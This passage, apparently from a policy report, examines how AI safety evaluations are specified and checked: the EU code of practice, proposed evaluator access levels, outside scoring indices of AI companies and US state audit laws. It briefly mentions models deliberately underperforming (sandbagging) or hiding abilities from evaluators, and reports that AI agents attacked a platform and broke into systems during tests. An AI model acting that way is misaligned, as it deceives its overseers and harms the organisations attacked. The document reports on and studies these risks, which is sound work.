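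Small evaluators might still struggle with a long list of requirements. Comparing an automated grader with human experts takes skilled people many hours, but it takes only minutes to record the model version, the settings, the number of runs and whether the safeguards were on. The ten members' document already recommends recording all of these. To make this a minimum standard, the network would have to change "should" to "must" and decide who may inspect the records.

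## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that AI developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act, whereas the guidance from NIST and the international network carries no penalty. The code's chapter on safety and security covers most parts of an AI safety evaluation. It describes the required quality of the tests mainly with adjectives such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and gives a few numbers for matters such as how much time evaluators should have.

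### How the code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because of "systemic risk", meaning harm that comes from the strongest models' capabilities and could spread widely. These developers must evaluate their models, look for ways they could be misused, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. The Act states these duties briefly, and the code describes how a developer can meet them. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk.

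Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them. A company that signs can point to the code, and the Commission's AI Office then assesses whether the company follows it. But the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

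OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission's list of signatories, which the website AI for Less Suffering quotes, also includes Cohere and IBM. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. The signatories have set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the code consistently.

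### Drafting without performance indicators

In the autumn of 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They wrote several drafts, with comments from developers, civil society and other experts, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) leaves out key performance indicators and states that the final code will not contain any either, which makes compliance much harder to measure. It strengthens the commitments on reporting instead. A developer therefore has to describe its tests to the AI Office in some detail, and the AI Office has to judge whether they were good enough. With indicators like those in the Sphere Handbook, the developer could have known in advance what would count as good enough.

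### What the code requires of an evaluation

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must assess at least four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. An appendix sets requirements for the tests.

| Subject | What the signatory must do | Indicator or adjective? |
|---|---|---|
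| Rigour | Run tests with "high scientific and technical rigour", so that results are accurate, apply outside the test and are reproducible | Adjective, with examples of evidence |
| Elicitation | Use at least "state-of-the-art" methods, and match the skills of likely attackers and the model's expected use | A comparison, with no measure |
| Safeguards | Test them with a breadth and depth "appropriate" to how much the release decision depends on them | Adjective |
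| Teams | Combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A PhD or three years of relevant work would indicate this | Close to an indicator, but the list is only "indicative" |
| Time | Allow enough for competent work. At least 20 business days is "appropriate" for most risks and methods | A number, given as an example |
| Access and resources | Provide "adequate" access, computing power, staff and engineering support | Adjective |
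| External evaluators | Have qualified, independent outsiders test the model as well | Yes/no, with two exceptions |

The glossary clarifies only some of these terms. It suggests that developers can demonstrate accuracy with "large enough" samples, repeated runs or measures of statistical significance. These resemble the items in a reporting checklist, but the developer may choose among them, and nobody has defined "large enough". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what developers of the most advanced models accept as best. These developers therefore help set their own standard, and if all of them gave evaluators too little time, they could claim that this was best practice.

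The elicitation requirement could become measurable if the code described the attackers whose skills testers must match. The code does something similar for security, where it defines one kind of outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A comparable definition for a cyberattack test could specify the staff, time and money testers should have for improving the model's performance. The figures would still be estimates, and the right ones would differ for a novice with a biology textbook and a criminal group, but an outsider could compare the testers' resources with them.

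The figure of 20 business days, or four weeks, already allows such a comparison. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, after the Act's duties for new models took effect. The company may still have kept its commitments, because the 20 days are an example, an exception may have applied, and other evaluators may have had longer. But the gap gives the AI Office a reason to ask for an explanation, as a low water figure at a camp would under the Sphere Handbook.

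The firmest indicators concern what developers send to the AI Office. A signatory's model report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for every relevant test. STREAM requires only one example question, which the developer selects. Random sampling makes it harder for developers to show only the most reassuring material, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The public may not see them, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

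Companies also largely set their own thresholds for danger. Each signatory must define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain how it uses them to decide whether a release is acceptable. Two companies could therefore choose very different thresholds for the same risk.

### The two exceptions to outside testing

A signatory may skip external evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have gone through the full risk assessment, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also not foresee any materially different way the new model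 could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The comparison of scores is an indicator that anyone with the results can check. It works well for a small model that is clearly weaker than its predecessor, but less well if both models score near the maximum on the benchmark. The other conditions guard against this, but they depend on the developer's judgement. The code also lets developers disregard small increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. Several small increases could add up to a large one if each new model became the reference for the next. The requirement that newer reference models go through the full assessment should limit this.

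The second exception applies when a company looks for qualified independent evaluators and can't appoint any. It must start early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. An outsider could check the dates of the call but couldn't tell from them whether the terms were reasonable. If a company offered poor access and strict secrecy, good evaluators might refuse, and the company could then claim the exception. The AI Office could guard against this by asking who applied, what the company offered and why each candidate was not appointed.

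To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. This definition does not mention competitors, so it leaves the same gap as AEF-1.

After release, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They normally can't delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, though they can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The 30-day limit is easy to check from two dates, and it protects evaluators better than a general promise of editorial freedom.

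### Three levels of access

AEF-1 requires "sufficient" technical access, which doesn't settle what "appropriate" access means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the term more specific by proposing three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below. They surveyed the access companies had given evaluators, existing standards, and research on other methods, and consulted experts.

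| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | What an evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question the model and read its answers and reasoning, use versions without safety training, and switch filters off | The model's instructions and tools, an outline of its training data, statements about the company's own tests, and details of its safeguards. At least 20 business days | Find obvious dangers, and tell a refusal from a lack of ability |
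| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on chosen data, change how it selects words, and see word probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed descriptions of the company's test methods and the model's settings. At least 20 business days | Bring out hidden abilities, estimate rare behaviour more accurately, and test safeguards more precisely |
| AL3 (white-box) | See and alter the model's internal states, change the objective used in further training, and inspect the filters directly | A breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts. More than 20 business days | Look for abilities the model may be concealing, and check the company's reported results |

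Suppose a model fails a test of its ability to break into a computer. At AL1, the evaluator can switch to a version without safety training and read its reasoning to see whether it refused or didn't know how. At AL2, the evaluator can train the model on examples of similar attacks. If it then succeeds after very little training, the original test probably underestimated what an attacker could get it to do. At AL3, the evaluator can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it deliberately performed badly (sandbagging).

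Word probabilities help evaluators detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. At AL2, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive word fragments. For short answers, this can replace a great deal of sampling. It is less useful for a long answer that the model could phrase in thousands of ways.

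More access also brings more risk, because an evaluator could leak a way around the model's safeguards or use word probabilities to work out details of its design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers and recording what evaluators do. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. Companies have already provided many elements of AL2 in separate cases. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government institutes in Britain and the United States details of their safeguards. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no evaluator seemed to have had white-box access to a closed commercial model.

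The levels turn much of the requirement into a checklist for evaluators, but they are less helpful in deciding which level a model needs. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 for "significant" jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or where a release depends on the results. A company and the AI Office could agree on every item in the table and still disagree about whether a jump was significant.

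Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, the three routes in the code's definition of "appropriate". They call AL1 the minimum for the most advanced models. But according to the code's introduction, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Under the researchers' mapping, the minimum would then often be AL2. The mapping is their interpretation, based on public information, and does not bind the AI Office.

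### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office has begun to define two other terms itself, "qualified" and "independent". The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the requirements that outside evaluators hired by developers should meet. The office chose applicants who had tested general-purpose models or worked on how to govern such tests. Experts from 19 organisations attended the online meeting on 15 July 2026. These requirements don't apply to experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations.

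The AI Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and published a report on the workshop on 21 October. According to the European Commission, participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change.

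A score could settle cases that the code's definition leaves open. An evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a developer and one that gets 60% both have a financial tie, but the second is much more likely to depend on the developer. The scoring system could set a threshold between them. It should also score skill and independence separately, with a minimum for each. If the AI Office only added the two scores together, a brilliant team that the developer controlled could outscore a competent team with no ties to the developer.

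This approach goes further than AEF-1 because the regulator, rather than the evaluator, could decide what counts as independent. The details will matter most for small evaluators, which may have only one or two clients and so could fail a strict test of financial independence even if they do honest work.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

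The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

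The requests are therefore partly a check on the outside testing that the code requires. They followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who took those incidents "very seriously", but the Commission did not announce finding a breach of the Act.

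A request must set a deadline and warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It is building secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 11 September the spokesman also raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this as the first time the Commission publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

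In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. By early December 2026 it had apparently not announced a fine or formal finding against any developer of a general-purpose model. Four months is short for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of a penalty is weak evidence of how well companies comply or how strict the Commission will be.

The AI Office does not appear to have published a check of the signatories either. The closest substitutes are outside comparisons. Two Future of Life Institute publications from November 2025, *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* and *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, compare eight companies' practices with the relevant parts of the code. They cover signatories such as Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Meta, which did not sign. Such comparisons can reveal gaps in what companies disclose, but the full model reports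 go to the AI Office, and only it can check most of the requirements.

### Fixed standards and how the code can change

Before the code was finished, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) argued in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that standards for AI evaluations could do harm if nobody kept them up to date. Standards go out of date because models gain new abilities, sometimes abruptly, people find new ways to use them, and test questions leak into training data. A rigid standard could also hold back the invention of better tests.

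Paskov and colleagues proposed that a taskforce of independent researchers, within one of the bodies that the AI Act created, maintain evaluation standards. They wanted the standards to promote four qualities: accurate results within the test, results that apply outside it, reproducibility, and portability, which means that different organisations can easily run the same test on their own equipment. The code requires the first three but does not list portability, which could become a practical problem for the Commission if it wants to repeat companies' tests in its own environments.

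Terms such as "state of the art" let the code's requirements rise without anyone rewriting it. A developer can't keep using a method from 2025 just because it was the best available when the code came out. Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and the AI Office can issue guidance. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example companies can copy freely, shows that much of the detail can go in documents that are easier to change than the code.

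Revising the code itself depends on the Commission. In a statement that accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters asked it to set up a regular review, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency updates in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to give continuous guidance on how to comply. A two-year cycle would be shorter than that of most aid handbooks, but developers can release several generations of AI models in that time.

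The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a threshold that may become outdated. Few models exceeded it when the Act passed. The drafters wrote the safety chapter for about five to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models.

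Some of the code's numbers, such as four weeks of testing and five random samples, go out of date more slowly because they don't depend on a particular benchmark. Evaluators may still need more of both as models become more complex. The code's adjectives last longer, but experts have to judge how they apply in each case. The drafters supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and warned that it would have to pay more and hire faster to compete for them.

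## Outside scoring of AI companies against their commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a framework for managing severe risks.

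Neither set of promises came with indicators, so outsiders wrote their own indicators and graded the companies. Most of the grades are low, and there is little sign that the grading has changed how companies test their models.

### From a promise to a score

In the seventh White House commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The same sentence covers safety research, privacy and the protection of children. Almost any company could claim to be doing these things already.

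Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, four of them for this sentence, and wrote criteria for each indicator. To earn the trust and safety point, a company must identify a trust and safety team, and its documents must indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Anthropic's score for the seventh commitment was as follows.

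| Indicator | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A company goal of accelerating safety work, but nothing on the team's powers | 0 |
| Advance AI safety research | Published research directions for building safer systems | 1 |
| Advance privacy | No relevant evidence | 0 |
| Protect children | Reports of child sexual abuse material to the American centre that collects them | 1 |

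Anthropic therefore scored 50%. Only Google and Inflection earned the first point.

The criteria make the promise checkable, but they are the researchers' interpretation of it. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Meta could have scored zero under a stricter rubric, and the wording of the White House text is not enough to determine which score is right.

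### Scores for the White House commitments

The study covered all 16 signatories and used only what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself could earn a company two points for sharing information with its peers, which explains a small part of the gap.

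| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs that content came from AI | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top figure is too high because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking. STREAM's scorers, by contrast, leave out criteria that don't apply. The eight companies that do make audio or image models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

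The lowest average, for securing model weights, is uncertain. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. The study's abstract gives this average as 17%, not 23%. The difference comes from the software company Palantir, which scores 0% in the introduction and 100% in the table of results, enough to move the average of 16 companies by six points.

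Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the promise to protect weights made little sense for them. Others may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. But at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points for this commitment, so Wang and colleagues think the rest could reveal more without helping thieves.

### The frameworks that followed Seoul

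SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The criteria come from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues, which adapted risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. The study reports that six other companies that had also promised to publish frameworks, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not done so.

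The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. Each area counts for a quarter of the total. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 50% if the framework addresses it moderately but with important gaps, and 100% if the treatment is exemplary. Raters can also give 10%, 25%, 75% or 90%. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

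Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best treatment of each criterion from its peers would score 54%. The study considers risk analysis the weakest area, because even this combination of best practices would reach only 39% there. Several individual topics did worse:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that they had not already listed, and none scored above 10%.
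- **Acceptable risk.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against this risk was 6%.
- **Outside findings.** All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with evaluators' reports.

The criteria describe an ideal, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it missed two-thirds of a minimum standard. The last result also depends on the study's decision to count only promises in the frameworks. Several of these companies had signed the European code, which limits how long they can delay an evaluator's findings.

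A fixed rubric is most useful when a company rewrites its framework. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It measured the speedup against the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates", and the company's score fell. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds, according to the website AI Lab Watch, which the study cites. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

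Such changes may not alter what a company does internally, and some may correct a badly chosen threshold, but neither company gave a clear reason for them. In February 2026, Anthropic did explain at length why it was removing its promise to pause development unilaterally. Its score of 34% is for the previous version of the policy, which contained that promise.

### Two indices and their trends

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards up to 100 points for disclosure about how a company builds its models, what they can do and how people use them. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the highest scores among ten companies in 2023 ranged from 47 to 54. The average score was 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

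Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some indicators, made others stricter and covered 13 companies, four of them new to the index, so its average isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The new companies can't account for the whole drop. An average of 40 across 13 companies is 520 points in total, so even if the four newcomers had all scored zero, the other nine would have averaged just under 58. The rest of the drop must come from harder indicators, less disclosure or both. Scoring the 2025 documents against the old indicators as well would show how much each contributed.

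The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than disclosure, with 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

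| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four got a lower grade the second time and one got a higher grade. Letter grades can exaggerate these changes. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. One passage of the index still lists its grade as a C+.

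This rubric changed too. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. A company's grade for current harms could therefore fall even if the company behaved as before, because the experts had new evidence to consider.

A few indicators have little to do with safety practice. Companies get credit on one for answering the institute's survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company could test its models carefully and still lose credit on both.

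### Published text and actual conduct

Scores based on documents can be too high or too low. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. A rater who read only the framework would have given credit for a promise that xAI did not keep. Other companies may do more than they publish. Only one of the eight White House commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything, so a zero on any of the other seven may mean only that a company did not publish what it did.

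The choice of evidence also affects the rankings. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's 20%, because Meta's text was more explicit about how harm could occur. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the *AI Safety Index*, which also covers research, tests and incidents.

News reports and court cases help correct for companies' flattering accounts of themselves. The index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. The Future of Life Institute still has to assume that official company reports are truthful, since it can't verify most of them.

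Companies can add to the evidence, but often don't. Five of the nine answered the 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for every earlier edition. Anthropic maintains a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend this approach to other companies, though a company's own account needs checking. Salesforce, for example, claimed credit for a programme that rewards people who report security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

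An assessor with access to the company can examine more than its documents. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for this designed at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessor first identifies who is responsible for each stage of an AI system's life, from the original idea to monitoring after release. The assessor then interviews those people, along with users and others the system affects, and examines the data, models and test results. Using a rubric called a maturity matrix, the assessor compares the findings with good practice at each stage, then recommends improvements in a final report.

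The team tried the process on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. These trials are early evidence that the process is usable and can find problems. They don't show that it makes systems safer, and neither tool resembles the most advanced general-purpose models. The process also requires the organisation's cooperation, so it could not replace outside scoring for companies that refuse to take part.

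### How far raters agree

For the White House study, two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. The companies earned about 53% of the available points. Two people who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the researchers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments, which suggests that clearer commitments would also produce more reliable scores.

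The frameworks study used a less demanding check, in which one researcher scored each criterion and two others then reviewed the scores. Reviewers who have already seen a score may be reluctant to move far from it. But the study publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them.

Readers of the *AI Safety Index* can't do this with the experts' grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Three Cs produce the same average as a B, a C and a D, but the second set would show that the experts disagreed about the company. They did disagree on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where some found little to evaluate and others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Publishing the range of grades without the experts' names would preserve confidentiality and show readers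 how much to trust each average.

### Averages and the weakest stage

Suppose an assessor rates four stages of an AI system's life from 1 (poor) to 4 (good). Design, data and testing each get a 4, but monitoring after release gets a 1. The average is 3.25, which looks good. Under a weakest-stage rule, the overall rating is the lowest of the four, so the system gets a 1.

A second system gets a 3 at every stage. Its average is lower than the first system's, but none of its stages is poor. If the minimum is a 2 at each stage, the second system passes and the first fails. The weakest-stage rule gives this result, while the average favors the first system. The rule therefore suits a minimum standard, in which every requirement is supposed to be necessary. For example, excellent testing before release doesn't help users if a fault appears afterwards and nobody is watching for it.

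Averages also depend on how the scorer groups the items. Google came third in the White House study with 77% of the points, ahead of Microsoft with 73%. The study gives each of its 30 indicators equal weight. If each of the eight commitments had equal weight instead, Microsoft would score 74% and Google 72%. The weakest-stage rule avoids arguments about weights, but it has other problems.

The rule treats every item as essential. Anthropic earned 80% of the points in the White House study but none for work on society's greatest challenges, such as climate change. The rule would give it 0% overall, although few people would call a lack of points on that item a safety failure. The rule also hides progress. Six of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* got an F for their plans to prevent extreme risks from future AI, so all six would get an F overall, and Meta's overall grade would not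 show its improvement.

Requiring a pass at every stage is also sensitive to mistakes. If an assessor has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a sound system at each of four stages, and the mistakes are independent, the system has a 34% chance of failing at least one. With 30 items, the chance would be 96%. A minimum standard should therefore apply this rule only to a short list of essential requirements and require a second person to check every failing score. An average can still help track progress above the minimum, as long as the scorer also publishes the separate results.

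### Whether low scores changed anything

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company changing how it tests its models because of a low score. The most promising sign that scoring influences companies is the rise in the transparency index after its first edition. The average in 2024 was higher than the best score in 2023, on the same indicators. Companies may have published more because they knew they would be scored, but differences in which companies took part or how the researchers collected information could also explain some of the rise. Companies can also publish more without improving their tests.

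Meta is the clearest example of improvement in the *AI Safety Index*. It failed the first edition in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article. It later got a D and a D+, and its latest framework describes threats in more detail. But Meta and four other companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law may have influenced these changes more than the grades did.

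While outsiders were scoring them, other companies weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The institute's reviewers found this at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic kept first place in the index despite retreating from its promise.

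*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests a reason for this pattern. The five Frontier Model Forum members it scored ranked in the middle. The researchers think large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, scoring may bring the worst performers up to the average without getting the best to improve further.

Scores may also influence companies indirectly, through other people who use them. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index that grades technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study drew on interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. An AI company might ignore its grade until a legislator or a large customer asks about it.

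The indices cover most of the leading AI developers, so a comparison like those in the Responsible Care studies isn't possible. A scorer could instead send each company detailed advice on a randomly chosen half of the 65 framework criteria, withhold advice on the other half for a year, and then check whether the first half had improved more. This would show whether feedback changes what companies write, but only someone with access to a company could find out whether it changes the company's tests.

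## American audit laws and the White House accord

Auditors can ask for an AI company's internal records and talk to its staff, while people who score companies from outside see only what the companies publish. In 2026 California, Illinois and Virginia passed laws on outside audits of AI, but only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo them. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a White House accord promising to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Neither the laws nor the accord appears to set measurable indicators, so the audits will depend on standards that state agencies, auditors or the companies have yet to write.

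### Laws in three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws in September 2026. SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI systems. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to write standards and procedures for these organisations, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

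The two laws described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* set rules for auditors, but neither seems to require developers to hire one, despite the article's headline. Later that month, Newsom asked a group of experts whether the state should require audits, which suggests that it did not already. His executive order also requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

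| Law | Who must undergo an audit | Who writes the criteria | Indicators | Cost of a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency, with working groups | None yet | No penalty, since audits are optional |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | The state, but only for the auditors' own conduct | None yet | None for developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier (the most capable) models, every year from 2028 | The law lists topics, and each developer writes its own safety framework | None named | Bad publicity, since the law has rules on publishing the results |
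| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Nobody yet. A state commission will recommend a law to license auditors | None yet | None |

In Illinois, a developer's framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects itself from cyberattacks and governs its decisions. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the bill, describes rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing audit results, but mentions no specific penalty for a bad result.

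If auditors mainly compare a company with its own framework, vague promises will be the easiest to keep. Suppose one developer promises 20 business days of outside testing before each major release but allows only 18, while another promises "appropriate" testing and allows three days. The auditor would fault the first developer and might pass the second. The first could avoid the finding next time by deleting the number from its framework, much as xAI left specific thresholds out of its final framework in 2025. The certification audits in Responsible Care had a similar weakness.

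### What California's expert group recommended

Newsom convened four experts: Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI Safety Institute. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and the state's emergency office, then wrote a report that Newsom released on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main proposal is that the state should set baseline standards instead of leaving them to the companies.

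CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describe how the audits would work:

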